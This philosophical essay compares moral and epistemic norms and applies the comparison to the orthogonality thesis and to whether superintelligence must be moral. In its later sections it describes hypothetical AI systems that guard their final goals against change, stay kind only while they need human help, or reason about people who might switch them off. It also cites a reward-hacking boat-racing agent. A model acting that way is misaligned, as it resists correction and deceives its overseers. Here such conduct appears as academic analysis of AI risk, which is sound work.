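Richard Joyce, who has defended moral error theory since 2001, complains that companions-in-guilt arguments confuse the theory with one argument for it. Even a perfect defence of categorical reasons wouldn't answer the other arguments for error theory. The philosopher Luke Elson, who discusses Joyce's complaint in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, thinks this understates the threat to the theory, because nearly all error theorists rely mainly on the argument that moral properties are strange. Without that argument, their case would be much weaker, though it wouldn't disappear.

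Cosker-Rowland has since described a version that would survive, in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*. It concerns second-personal reasons, which depend on one person's authority to make demands of another. If you are standing on a stranger's foot, part of your reason to move is that he is entitled to demand it. Cosker-Rowland argues that no reasons of this sort are irreducibly normative, even if some other reasons are. Reasons for belief aren't second-personal. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature whether or not anyone has the authority to demand that you believe it. If morality requires second-personal reasons, an error theory about morality needn't extend to reasons for belief.

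A more developed challenge starts from explanation. Joyce and Olson both defend it, and Wittwer sets it out as follows:

1. The best explanation of why people have their moral beliefs doesn't involve moral facts.
2. If so, we should believe that there are no moral facts.
3. So we should believe that there are no moral facts.

The explanation in the first premise is evolutionary. Our ancestors did better if they believed in leopards when leopards were near, so an account of why we can recognize leopards has to mention leopards. They also did better if they believed they had special duties to their children, but that is because parents who believed this raised more children, which explains the belief equally well whether or not the duties are real. The second premise is a version of Occam's razor that tells us not to believe in things that explain nothing. For example, once we can explain why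 people believed in witches without supposing that there were any, we conclude that there weren't.

A defender of moral facts can make the familiar reply by drawing on the work of the American philosopher Sharon Street. Natural selection also explains why people trust induction, and saying that our ancestors had grasped a fact about what they *ought* to believe adds nothing to that explanation. By the same reasoning, we should conclude that there are no epistemic facts. Since that is absurd, the defender concludes, something must be wrong with the argument against moral facts.

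Wittwer accepts that epistemic facts explain no more than moral ones do, but he argues that the reply fails. Occam's razor, as the argument uses it, is itself an epistemic norm, because it tells us what we should believe. Anyone who uses it to reject epistemic facts is committed to thinking both that there is at least one such fact and that they should believe there are none, which is irrational. Using the razor against moral facts doesn't create this problem, because the razor isn't a moral norm. Moral facts are therefore open to an objection that nobody can coherently bring against epistemic facts.

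Wittwer considers two ways to repair the reply. The first treats the razor as advice only for people who want true beliefs. He answers that the error theorist in this debate has already granted that there are genuine epistemic facts, so the defender can't switch to hypothetical ones. The second weakens the conclusion to say that we have no obligation to believe in epistemic facts. But we don't just suspend judgement about witches, we believe there are none, and the weaker conclusion wouldn't threaten moral facts enough to need an answer.

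The first of these points limits who can use the argument. Its second premise is a claim about what we should believe, so someone like Streumer, who rejects every "should", can't use the argument as stated. An error theorist who takes the razor as advice for truth-seekers can still use it, but then the parallel argument against epistemic facts no longer undermines itself. The argument suits someone who accepts binding epistemic norms but rejects moral ones, a combination that companions-in-guilt arguments were meant to rule out. Such a person also needs the razor to be correct, not just a principle we happen to hold, since a mind with an anti-Occamian prior would reject it.

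Wittwer exempts epistemic facts from the razor because we can't reason about what exists without relying on some of them. His argument doesn't show that they explain anything. He leaves open whether moral facts could be exempt for a similar reason, and he mentions the proposal that they are indispensable to deliberation, even if they explain nothing. A person deciding whether to intervene against the cruel stranger can't deliberate without supposing that some considerations count for more than others. If epistemic facts are exempt because we need norms in inquiry, facts about what to do might be exempt because we need norms in deliberation. But the person could deliberate by asking only what would best serve the things she cares about. She would then be relying on reasons that depend on her desires, which error theorists don't need to deny.

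## Whether practical success separates epistemic from moral norms

Someone who deliberates only about how to serve the things she cares about still has to predict what her actions will do. If her predictions keep failing, she ends up with less of what she wants, and she can regret this without accepting anyone else's values. Clippy, the machine that wants only paperclips, needn't have any such regret about its goal. This is the most natural reason for treating bad priors and alien values differently:

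1. An agent that acts on false expectations usually gets less of what it wants than it would with accurate ones.
2. In a world like ours, a counter-inductive prior produces mostly false expectations.
3. So in a world like ours, an agent with such a prior usually fails by its own standards, whatever it wants.
4. An agent with alien values and accurate expectations need not fail by its own standards.
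5. So we can criticize a bad prior by the standards of the agent that has it, but we can't always criticize alien values that way.

### The same bets for medicine and for paperclips

Two agents each bet one unit at even odds on every draw from an urn. Of the 100 balls drawn, 80 are red and 20 are white. One agent bets on the colour it has seen more often, and the other bets against that colour. Once red is ahead, which usually takes only a few draws, the first agent wins on every red ball and loses on every white one, so it finishes about 80 − 20 = 60 units ahead. The second finishes about 60 units behind.

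The agents' winnings don't depend on whether they plan to spend them on medicine or paperclips. Exchanging goals wouldn't change either agent's total, but exchanging priors would make the winner the loser. Counter-induction wouldn't even help an agent that wanted to lose its money. With red ahead, the agent would expect white, so it would bet on red to lose and would make money instead.

The loser can't predict its losses. If it forecasts by the reversed form of Laplace's rule, after 80 reds and 20 whites it gives white a probability of 81/102, or about 79 per cent, so it expects to gain about 0.59 units on its next bet.

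### Whether the loser will go on losing

The losing agent can accept that it is 60 units down and still deny that it has a bad prior. Its losses show only that it has failed so far. To predict that it will lose another 60 over the next 100 draws, we have to expect the reds to keep coming, which is induction. Schurz's meta-induction would limit the agent's losses if it doubted its prior, but it doesn't.

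Still, whether it loses depends on the balls, not on whether anyone has persuaded it. If the next 100 draws are like the last, it will lose about 60 more units. If they are mostly white, the other agent will start losing, at least until white overtakes red in its count. Unless the two strategies tie, one agent will do worse by a standard both accept. We need induction to predict which one, but not to know that there is a fact about it.

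No sequence of balls could show in the same way that wanting paperclips is a mistake. Some goals are impossible to achieve. For example, an agent that wants to write down the largest prime number will always fail, because there is no largest prime. But an equally strange goal that could be achieved would not have this defect.

### Beliefs that no bet depends on

Practical success tests only the beliefs that affect what an agent gets. A baker who believes that the earth is 6,000 years old can run an excellent bakery, though a geologist who believed it might have trouble finding oil. An agent whose prior differed from ours only about events after its own death would never do worse because of it.

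People can also profit from false beliefs. An official may keep his job because he sincerely believes the president's absurd economic forecasts, while a colleague who follows the evidence loses hers. He has done better by his own standards, but he has still ignored the evidence.

A defender of the argument can reply that we should judge priors as a whole, since nobody knows in advance which questions will matter. This explains why a general habit of following the evidence is useful, but not what is wrong with making an exception for a question that the agent knows will never matter to it, or for one where it knows that being wrong will benefit it.

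### Scoring priors by their reliability

One way to cover these cases is to measure accuracy instead of profit. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* does this for priors. It draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across situations relevantly similar to the believer's own. A probability can be more or less accurate, rather than true or false, and one common measure of its accuracy is 1 minus the squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

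The reliability score of a probability is its average accuracy over all relevantly similar situations. Beddor illustrates this with two such situations, one rainy and one sunny. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.9 scores 0.99 in the rainy one and 0.19 in the sunny one, an average of 0.59. Someone who gives it 0.2 scores 0.36 and 0.96, an average of 0.66. A prior is justified only if its score is high enough, and Beddor suggests setting the threshold at the highest score the agent can achieve on that topic.

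The same calculation gives the two agents at the urn different scores. Suppose the next ball is red in 80 per cent of the relevantly similar situations. An agent that uses Laplace's rule gives red a probability of about 0.79 after the 100 draws and scores 0.84. The agent that uses the reversed rule gives red about 0.21 and scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.75 it would get by always saying one half. These scores do not depend on whether anyone places a bet.

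The most reliable prior divides its probability equally among the relevantly similar situations and assigns none to others. Unlike the uniform prior in the no-free-lunch theorems, it allows a mind to learn, because in a world like ours patterns continue in most of the relevant situations.

This standard isn't circular in itself, since it is defined in terms of accuracy and similarity, without reference to a rule of inference or a "reasonable" mind. A coherent mind that approves of itself can also fail it. Beddor's example is Ira, who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green each time he sees a green one. Ira wrongly expects his way of updating to be the most reliable. He would do better to apply Bayes's rule to an inductive prior than to his own.

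The circularity returns when we use the standard to choose a prior. A mind that expects darkness next Wednesday and one that expects a sunrise disagree about which situations resemble their own, so each will calculate that its own prior scores higher. As with Alston's defence of perception, we may be justified without being able to demonstrate it to someone who reasons differently.

The standard also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. Beddor imagines a benevolent demon who arranges the world to suit Ira, so that each time Ira observes a green emerald, the proportion of green ones among the rest falls. The demon does the same in all nearby possible worlds. If those are the relevant situations, Ira's prior is reliable and therefore justified. Someone who dislikes this result can instead count only situations in which conditions are normal for Ira's faculties, which excludes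 demons.

That option is awkward if "normal" means the conditions in which the faculties perform their function, a reading Beddor mentions. Engineers might build a counter-inductive machine for a world where patterns reverse, then deliver it to ours by mistake. Its normal conditions would be those of the other world, so its prior would count as reliable even while it kept losing bets here. If reliability is measured in nearby worlds instead, the machine's prior counts as unreliable, but so does that of a person who reasons exactly as we do and whom a demon systematically deceives.

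Moral realists could make a parallel proposal, that a moral outlook is justified if it tends to be accurate about moral facts. But scoring an outlook this way requires moral facts, which error theorists deny exist. Beddor's scores require only facts about rain and emeralds, which nobody in the debate denies. This is the most secure of the differences considered so far, but it doesn't explain why anyone ought to be accurate. Beddor assumes, as many reliabilists and Bayesians do, that truth or accuracy is the ultimate source of epistemic value.

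### People who don't care about the truth

Epistemic instrumentalists answer that epistemic norms bind people only as means to ends they already have. On this view, the losing agent ought to change its prior because better forecasts would get it more of what it wants, such as medicine or paperclips. This account doesn't require the irreducible reasons for belief that error theorists find suspicious.

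The American philosopher Thomas Kelly published an influential critique of this view in 2003. One of his examples concerns a person who doesn't want to know how a film ends. Suppose a stranger describes the last scene to her before she sees it. She now has a strong reason to believe that the film ends that way. The belief serves none of her goals and frustrates one, so she would have no reason to hold it if evidence gave her reasons only for beliefs that served her goals.

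An instrumentalist could appeal again to the habit of believing reliable witnesses, which generally serves the listener well. But the listener knows that here the habit will only spoil her evening, and what the stranger said still seems to be a reason to believe it. Some instrumentalists appeal instead to the aims of the groups she belongs to, since her neighbours all benefit if people follow the evidence. That makes the norm independent of her own wishes, but then instrumentalists have to explain why it has authority over members who don't share the group's aims. Telling people to be moral for the good of society raises the same question.

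Instrumentalists can instead deny that the film-goer has any genuine reason to believe the stranger, as Cowie's comparison with chess would allow. They could still explain why epistemic norms apply so widely, because nearly every goal depends on accurate expectations about something. Keeping promises is useful for many goals too, but mainly to agents who need other people's trust. An agent powerful enough to take what it wants could do without that trust, but it would still need to know where things were and what would happen when it reached for them. The two kinds of norm therefore differ greatly in how useful they are, but it is less clear that this difference makes one kind binding and the other not.

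### Whether an agent must take the means to its ends

Instrumentalists assume that agents ought to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard observes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008) that most philosophers find this requirement uncontroversial but have said little about its basis. If it depends on a further desire to take the means to one's ends, it doesn't apply to someone without that desire. But if it applies to agents whatever they want, it seems to be a categorical norm.

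Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2023) describes the two traditions behind this dispute. Philosophers who follow Hume try to explain every "ought" by desires and aversions, and say we use reason to work out how to satisfy them. Rationalists, following Kant, take "ought" to express a command of reason that doesn't depend on desires. They object that the Humean explanation already relies on one such command, to pursue one's ends effectively.

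Korsgaard thinks that empiricists such as Hume can't explain how the instrumental principle guides people, and that rationalists can't explain how it motivates them. Suppose a patient wants to be cured, knows that an injection is the only cure, and refuses it. If her end is whatever she wants most, her refusal shows that she wanted to avoid the needle more than she wanted to be cured. She hasn't violated the principle, and nobody ever could, so it can't guide anyone. But if the principle is simply a truth that she can learn, she could accept it and still refuse the injection, just as the Tortoise accepted every premise and still didn't draw the conclusion.

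Korsgaard herself holds that the instrumental principle and moral requirements both get their authority from the agent's autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. She also argues that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are some ends they are required to have. Another abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* calls it "incoherent" to hold that practical reason requires only taking the means to our ends.

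If Korsgaard is right, anyone who says that the losing agent violates a requirement of reason must accept that reason also requires something of agents in their choice of goals. This isn't yet enough to condemn Clippy, because the required goals might be prudent ones, such as an agent's own survival, and a machine could have good reasons to survive and still spend its whole existence making paperclips. Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that reason requires moral goals.

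Other philosophers try to separate instrumental norms from moral ones. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do given what they want, and argues against Korsgaard that these imperatives can exist without moral norms. It separates the theoretical question of which means would achieve an end from the question of what the agent should then do. The urn settles only the first question. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that Korsgaard confuses instrumental norms with moral ones by giving them a common source. Finlay is sceptical of the instrumental norm itself.

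If the moral error theorist says that the loser *ought* to change its prior regardless of what it wants, she relies on a categorical norm, so she can't object to morality on the ground that all such norms are impossible. If she joins Finlay in doubting the instrumental norm, she can say only that the loser will have fewer paperclips than it would with a better prior. Bad priors would still differ from alien values in their effects, but she could no longer say that bad priors violate a genuine norm while alien values violate a fictitious one.

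### Whether natural selection tracked the truth

Another way to separate the two cases is to look at the history of human beliefs. Natural selection plausibly favoured broadly accurate expectations about things like water and predators, though accuracy doesn't always help survival. An animal that flees at every rustle in the grass is usually wrong about predators but may live longer than one that waits to be sure.

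Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that value judgements have a different history. People in all cultures tend to think they have reason to stay alive, help their families and return favours. Street imagines creatures with the reverse judgements, who count the fact that something would save their life as a reason *against* doing it, and someone's kindness as a reason to harm them. Creatures that acted on these judgements would have left few descendants.

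Street thinks evolution acted on simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than on fully formed moral opinions, which people probably don't inherit. Chimpanzees seem to feel that they should help others who have groomed them or shared food with them, and humans later put similar feelings into words. She admits that the details are speculative, and that culture and rational reflection have also shaped what people value.

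Street's dilemma is for realists, who hold that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. If natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, it could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of our value judgements would probably be mistaken. Street compares relying on natural selection to setting sail for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived because they could recognize the truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation, because value judgements such as the belief in special duties to one's children would have helped people to leave descendants whether or not they were true.

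One of her reversed judgements is that danger counts as a reason to act. A creature that accepts this judgement will throw itself off a cliff, and in doing so it does what it values. A counter-inductive creature, whose priors are bad, may walk off the same cliff even though it wants to live, because it expects not to fall when everyone before it has fallen. Natural selection eliminates both creatures, but only the second has made a mistake by its own standards.

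Realists have answered both sides of the dilemma. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. His position is easiest to understand if moral facts are natural facts. If fairness consisted in allowing people to cooperate without resentment, for example, our ancestors could have benefited from noticing which arrangements were fair. It would be much harder to argue that they benefited from noticing facts that have no effects.

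Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers whether pleasure is usually good. If it is, natural selection led us to many correct value judgements by making us value what we enjoy, even though nobody had to detect goodness. If it isn't, many of our value judgements are mistaken, and realists can accept that sceptical result. Skarsaune concludes that in either case the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

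Skarsaune's reply is consistent, but a machine built to value paperclips could use it just as well. It could reason that if paperclips are good, its designers fortunately gave it the right values. The reply therefore doesn't help us decide between that machine and ourselves. A counter-inductive mind that approves of its own rule is in much the same position, except that the balls drawn from the urn will eventually show how accurate its forecasts were. Showing that the machine is wrong about the value of paperclips would require a comparable test of value, which the reply doesn't supply.

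### Street's own view of reasons for belief

According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a critical course handout, Street later extended her evolutionary argument about morality to inductive reasons for belief and concluded that they depend on our attitudes too. She therefore doesn't use evolution to separate epistemic norms from moral ones. She distinguishes the claim that a fact makes something more likely, as the moon's lack of water makes it likely that nobody lives there, from the claim that the fact is *therefore* a reason to believe it.

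Evolution gives us grounds to trust beliefs about water holes more than beliefs about duties. But a belief about what the evidence gives us reason to believe is also a belief about a norm, so it needs the same defence as a belief about duties.

Street supports her view with the example of a man who grants that the moon's condition makes life there unlikely, but counts only amusing considerations as reasons for or against believing that life exists there. She thinks he doesn't really believe anything about life on the moon, because to believe something is partly to treat whatever bears on its truth as a reason. She infers that nobody can be badly wrong about the second claim, since anyone who ignored it would no longer have beliefs. The claim therefore isn't true independently of believers' attitudes, on her view.

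*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* finds a gap in this argument. Even if the man has no genuine beliefs about life on the moon, he may still have a genuine belief about the norm. He could consider the evidence for the norm in the ordinary way, including the fact that a respected philosopher accepts it, and wrongly conclude that the norm is false. If so, people can be mistaken about epistemic norms, and this part of Street's case against realism fails.

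Her example also doesn't apply to the counter-inductive mind, because that mind does treat whatever it thinks bears on the truth as a reason. Its mistake, if it makes one, is in the first claim, about likelihood. If claims about likelihood are normative, Street applies her evolutionary dilemma to them as well. If they are not, there can be a plain fact about which forecasts are more accurate, but the further claim that the mind *ought* to prefer the accurate ones doesn't follow from that fact.

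## What the comparison implies for the orthogonality thesis

A mind that makes accurate forecasts can use them for many different purposes, whether or not it ought to prefer accurate forecasts. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis think it can use them for almost any purpose. The commenter prase suggested something close to this in 2008, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording.

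### What the thesis claims

Bostrom wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent an agent that could in principle exist.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be very good at planning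 how to get what he prefers, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom allows for exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally, because an agent couldn't function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material. He therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. For machines people could actually build, he argues only that high intelligence constrains their possible final goals extremely little.

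Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* also distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, for any goal that an agent could feasibly pursue, some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent needn't be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. To test the strong form, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat and do research along the way. If the strong form is true, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as we would be. The strong form would be false if the machine could keep its goal only through a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, since that defect would also make it worse at making them.

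Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes. They say that for every mind that could work out how to make cubes in return for payment, there is another possible mind with the same calculations connected directly to its actions. They think it is almost never much harder to pursue a goal for its own sake than as a means to something else. The cube-maker could do brilliantly in a written ethics exam, but its answers would not affect what it did.

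Giving a machine a new final goal resembles building M*, the machine designed to reject a chosen argument, but it threatens the machine's competence less. Rejecting induction would change nearly all of a machine's expectations, whereas a new final goal can leave them unchanged. So Bostrom's thesis could not be defended if it were about priors instead of goals. A mind that always expects the sun not to rise is bad at prediction in our world, and to that extent it isn't intelligent in his sense.

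### Equal objectivity without equal pressure

Someone who accepts the comparison between moral and epistemic norms may be tempted to use it against the thesis:

1. Moral norms are as objective as epistemic norms.
2. Sufficiently intelligent minds converge on good epistemic norms.
3. So sufficiently intelligent minds converge on good moral norms.

Companions-in-guilt arguments try to establish the first premise, but even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died is as objective as the boiling point of water. Chemists everywhere agree about water because they can measure it, and anyone who gets it wrong will spoil experiments. Historians could not reach agreement about Caesar's hair however intelligent they were, because no trace of the answer remains.

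Minds that are good at prediction tend to agree about sunrises because those that predict them wrongly can see their mistake, and because we wouldn't call a mind good at prediction if it kept getting them wrong. An agent that bets against the more common colour of ball loses money whether it wants medicine or paperclips, but wanting paperclips doesn't by itself cause a similar loss.

The second premise is also too strong. A competent mind can reject a single theorem or the accepted age of the earth, and the merging theorems apply only to minds whose priors don't rule out what the others think possible. Intelligence makes minds agree on the questions their forecasts depend on, so anyone making the argument needs a reason to think moral questions are among them.

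### What a valid argument needs

The mathematician Olle Häggström described a better argument in 2018. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), reconstructs it from three views: that there are objective moral truths, that they are knowable, and that moral judgement motivates. With the missing steps filled in, it becomes:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind learns them.
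3. Any mind that sincerely judges that it ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. This motivation is strong enough to govern the mind's final goals.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent mind has morally good final goals.

The third premise is motivational internalism. Externalists reject it because they think a person can sincerely judge that an act is right and have no motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics in which about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. From these figures alone, the share holding both views could be anywhere from about 6 to 41 per cent. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the combination less common than if the two views were unrelated.

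If there are no moral truths for a mind to learn, intelligence might still lead to good behaviour in some other way. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three possibilities: a machine might find kindness useful, have a lasting kind disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent machine unless people design the machine for it. For instance, a machine that is kind only because it needs human help has no reason to stay kind once it can manage alone.

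If moral truths exist but the second premise is false, an extremely intelligent mind may never come to believe them. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis could then be true even if moral beliefs motivate the minds that hold them. He also suggests that engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs produce desires wouldn't apply to such a system.

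If externalism is true instead, Clippy could sincerely judge that it ought to stop, yet carry on without any reluctance. Many internalists would allow this too, because they hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and Clippy may be neither.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A smoker can judge that she ought to quit, feel some motivation to do so, and still light another cigarette. Bostrom observes that a standing desire could similarly override any motivation an agent gets from its beliefs. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that engineers can't write such a desire directly into a machine, because they train the machine and have to accept whatever desires it develops.

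That is a reason to doubt that engineers could install an overriding love of paperclips on purpose, but training might produce one by accident. The doubt also concerns what people are likely to build, whereas Bostrom's claim concerns what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes some advocates of AI safety for the opposite mistake of inferring that an unfriendly AI is likely because one is possible.

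An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis for machines that people could build. The first view is that there are some goals no such superintelligence could have, and the second is that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. The draft argues that the second view is very unlikely, because designers with unusual goals would do everything they could to make their machines keep those goals, and all of these designers would have to fail. This counts against a claim about every machine, but it leaves open whether machines would often develop good goals when nobody was trying to prevent it.

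### Why intelligence might bring good goals with it

Intelligent people seem better at moral reasoning than unintelligent ones, other things being equal. Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Most of the leading researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler.

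The example is weaker than it looks. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics, so many of the scientists who left had little choice. Armstrong lists scientists whose politics and ethics varied enormously, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and enthusiastic Nazi. And even if clever people tend to be kinder, they have human brains and human upbringings, so the tendency may not extend to other kinds of mind.

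Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, rely on a more general human ability to reflect on our goals, conclude that some of them are bad, and give them up. Someone who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing. A machine that greatly exceeded humans in every intellectual respect should be able to ask the same question, so they think it would take substantial new arguments to show that such a machine could have any goal at all.

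They accept Bostrom's thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But they doubt that a machine with only this ability could escape human control, since even a very strong chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. The chess comparison isn't very reassuring, because a machine that could make paperclips in many different environments would have to understand people, including those who might switch it off. It could predict how those people would reflect on their goals without reflecting on its own goals.

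The philosopher Peter Railton offers a deeper reason to expect machines to have good goals. In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may have a common root. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, engineers couldn't easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so strictly he doesn't contradict Bostrom. But if the two abilities usually develop together, the machines people actually build might well turn out good.

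This version of the realist case gains most from the comparison between moral and epistemic norms, because it gives them a shared cause. It is also a claim about how minds learn, which researchers could investigate without first settling whether moral facts exist.

### Dung's reply

Dung answers that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to change it. A superintelligence might be the best of all moral philosophers and perfectly able to reconsider its goals, but if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will usually have no reason to adopt another, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Similarly, he says, someone whose only aim is for their football team to win has a reason to avoid any change of heart that might lead them to join the other side. There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal if others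 could inspect its goals and would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

People change their final goals, which seems to count against this reply. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by reflection. He also thinks that people and machines may differ, because training fixes many AI systems' goals separately from their reasoning.

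His evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a numerical reward for some results and learns to obtain more of it. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. In 2016 OpenAI reported that a program it had trained on a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race, a skill that nobody would call worthwhile.

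The boat example shows that a machine can be skilled at one game without having sensible goals. Railton's suggestion concerns much broader abilities, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could train those with just as wide a range of rewards. His argument about the football supporter doesn't settle this, because it only explains why a mind would keep a goal that is already fixed if it understands what would change that goal. If a machine's goals change while it is still learning, it may not yet be able to protect them.

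Dung's reply to Häggström is more decisive. He grants the strong form of internalism, on which sincere moral judgement always motivates. He then considers amoralists, who can teach ethics and give good moral advice but are unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists can accept that such people could exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict that knowledge of ethics will cause anyone to behave well.

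If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that it wasn't judging sincerely, but the people die whether or not it was sincere. Dung's defence of the third premise of the argument above also weakens the second. If judging that killing is wrong requires a motive not to kill, the machine's skill in argument and prediction is no longer enough to show that it has learned that killing is wrong.

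A moral realist could insist that a mind without genuine moral judgements lacks some knowledge, and so falls short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that redefining "superintelligence" this way changes nothing about what the mind can do. To refute the orthogonality thesis as he understands it, the realist would have to show that lacking this knowledge makes the mind worse at prediction or planning.

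### The paperclip maximizer and the creationist

In the discussion under Hallquist's *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, readers compared Clippy with a creationist. The discussion began when one reader asked whether Clippy should count as insufficiently sane because it fails to reach true conclusions about morality.

One commenter distinguished three machines that people might have in mind. The first wrongly thinks that the English word "moral" means "producing many paperclips". The second knows what the word means but wrongly thinks that making paperclips would help living, conscious beings. The third makes neither mistake and has no interest in helping such beings. The first two resemble the creationist, because each has a false belief that evidence could correct. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis worry about the third.

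Whether the third machine knows what is moral depends on what "moral" means. If the word refers to a list of human values, Clippy can learn the list. A critic in the thread replied that the word roughly means "what one should do", and that defining morality by a list of values is like defining truth as "the earth is 5 billion years old, etc." Another reader compared Clippy to aliens who arrive on a planet where everyone has always spoken one language. The planet's philosophers might argue over whether the aliens have "the Language", when the aliens plainly have *a* language, just as Clippy has values that differ from ours.

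The creationist may write perfect exam answers about radioactive decay and still think that the earth is 6,000 years old. He knows what geologists believe but doesn't believe it himself. Similarly, perfect answers on an ethics exam would show only that Clippy knows what people judge to be right. No exam could settle whether Clippy also judges those things to be right.

Now suppose that both go further and accept the conclusion. Clippy can still go on making paperclips, but a creationist who accepts that the earth is 4.5 billion years old can't go on believing that it is 6,000 years old. This is because accepting that something is true means believing it, whereas one can accept that an act is right without doing it. Someone who knows how old the earth is but doesn't care still has a correct belief, and will use it if they ever need to find oil.

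The nearest parallel to Clippy in matters of belief is a person who agrees that the evidence supports a claim but doesn't believe it. A nervous passenger may admit that the statistics show flying is safe and still expect the plane to crash. If she really expects this, and isn't just frightened, her opinion about the evidence doesn't affect her forecast, much as Clippy's moral opinions don't affect what it does. But a mind that reasoned like the passenger about everything would be bad at prediction, and therefore at making paperclips, whereas Clippy's indifference to morality doesn't make it worse at either.

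### Moral claims that predict nothing

A truth that some minds can know isn't necessarily one that every competent mind will learn, and this is where differences between priors matter most. Yet most people on both sides of the debate assume that a superintelligence would at least know the moral truths, if there are any. Dung grants this when he sets out Häggström's argument, provided the moral truths are knowable.

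Bayes's rule can be written in terms of odds. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Let H be the claim that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Suppose that H makes no observation more or less likely than its denial does. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the odds on H never change. If one mind starts with a probability of 0.9 for H and another with 0.01, each will still have its original probability after studying every nerve and every society on earth, even if the two come to agree about everything they can observe. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns events in the data that both minds see, so it doesn't imply that they will agree about H.

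No evidence will show the second mind that it is wrong, and assigning H a low probability won't lose it any bets. It can also predict what people will call bad, since that is observable, so it can pass every ethics exam. It is competent by every test of forecasting, but it doesn't believe that suffering is bad.

A realist may reply that moral claims do imply predictions. If fairness is a natural fact about how people cooperate, a mind can discover by observation which arrangements are fair. But it may still doubt that it should prefer them, and observing more cooperation won't remove that doubt. A realist could also predict that people who think carefully about ethics will come to agree, because they are all discovering the same truths. Growing agreement would then be some evidence for moral truths. But people who have similar brains and trade with one another might come to agree anyway,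 and the more likely this is, the weaker the evidence.

A better reply comes from mathematics. The theorems of arithmetic aren't forecasts either, yet we expect every competent mind to accept most of them. One reason is that nearly all planning uses arithmetic. An engineer who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will miscalculate the load a bridge can bear. Competent minds also accept many theorems that nobody has ever used, because the theorems follow from axioms they already accept. Minds that shared some moral premises would likewise accept the conclusions that follow from them, but Clippy may have no moral premises.

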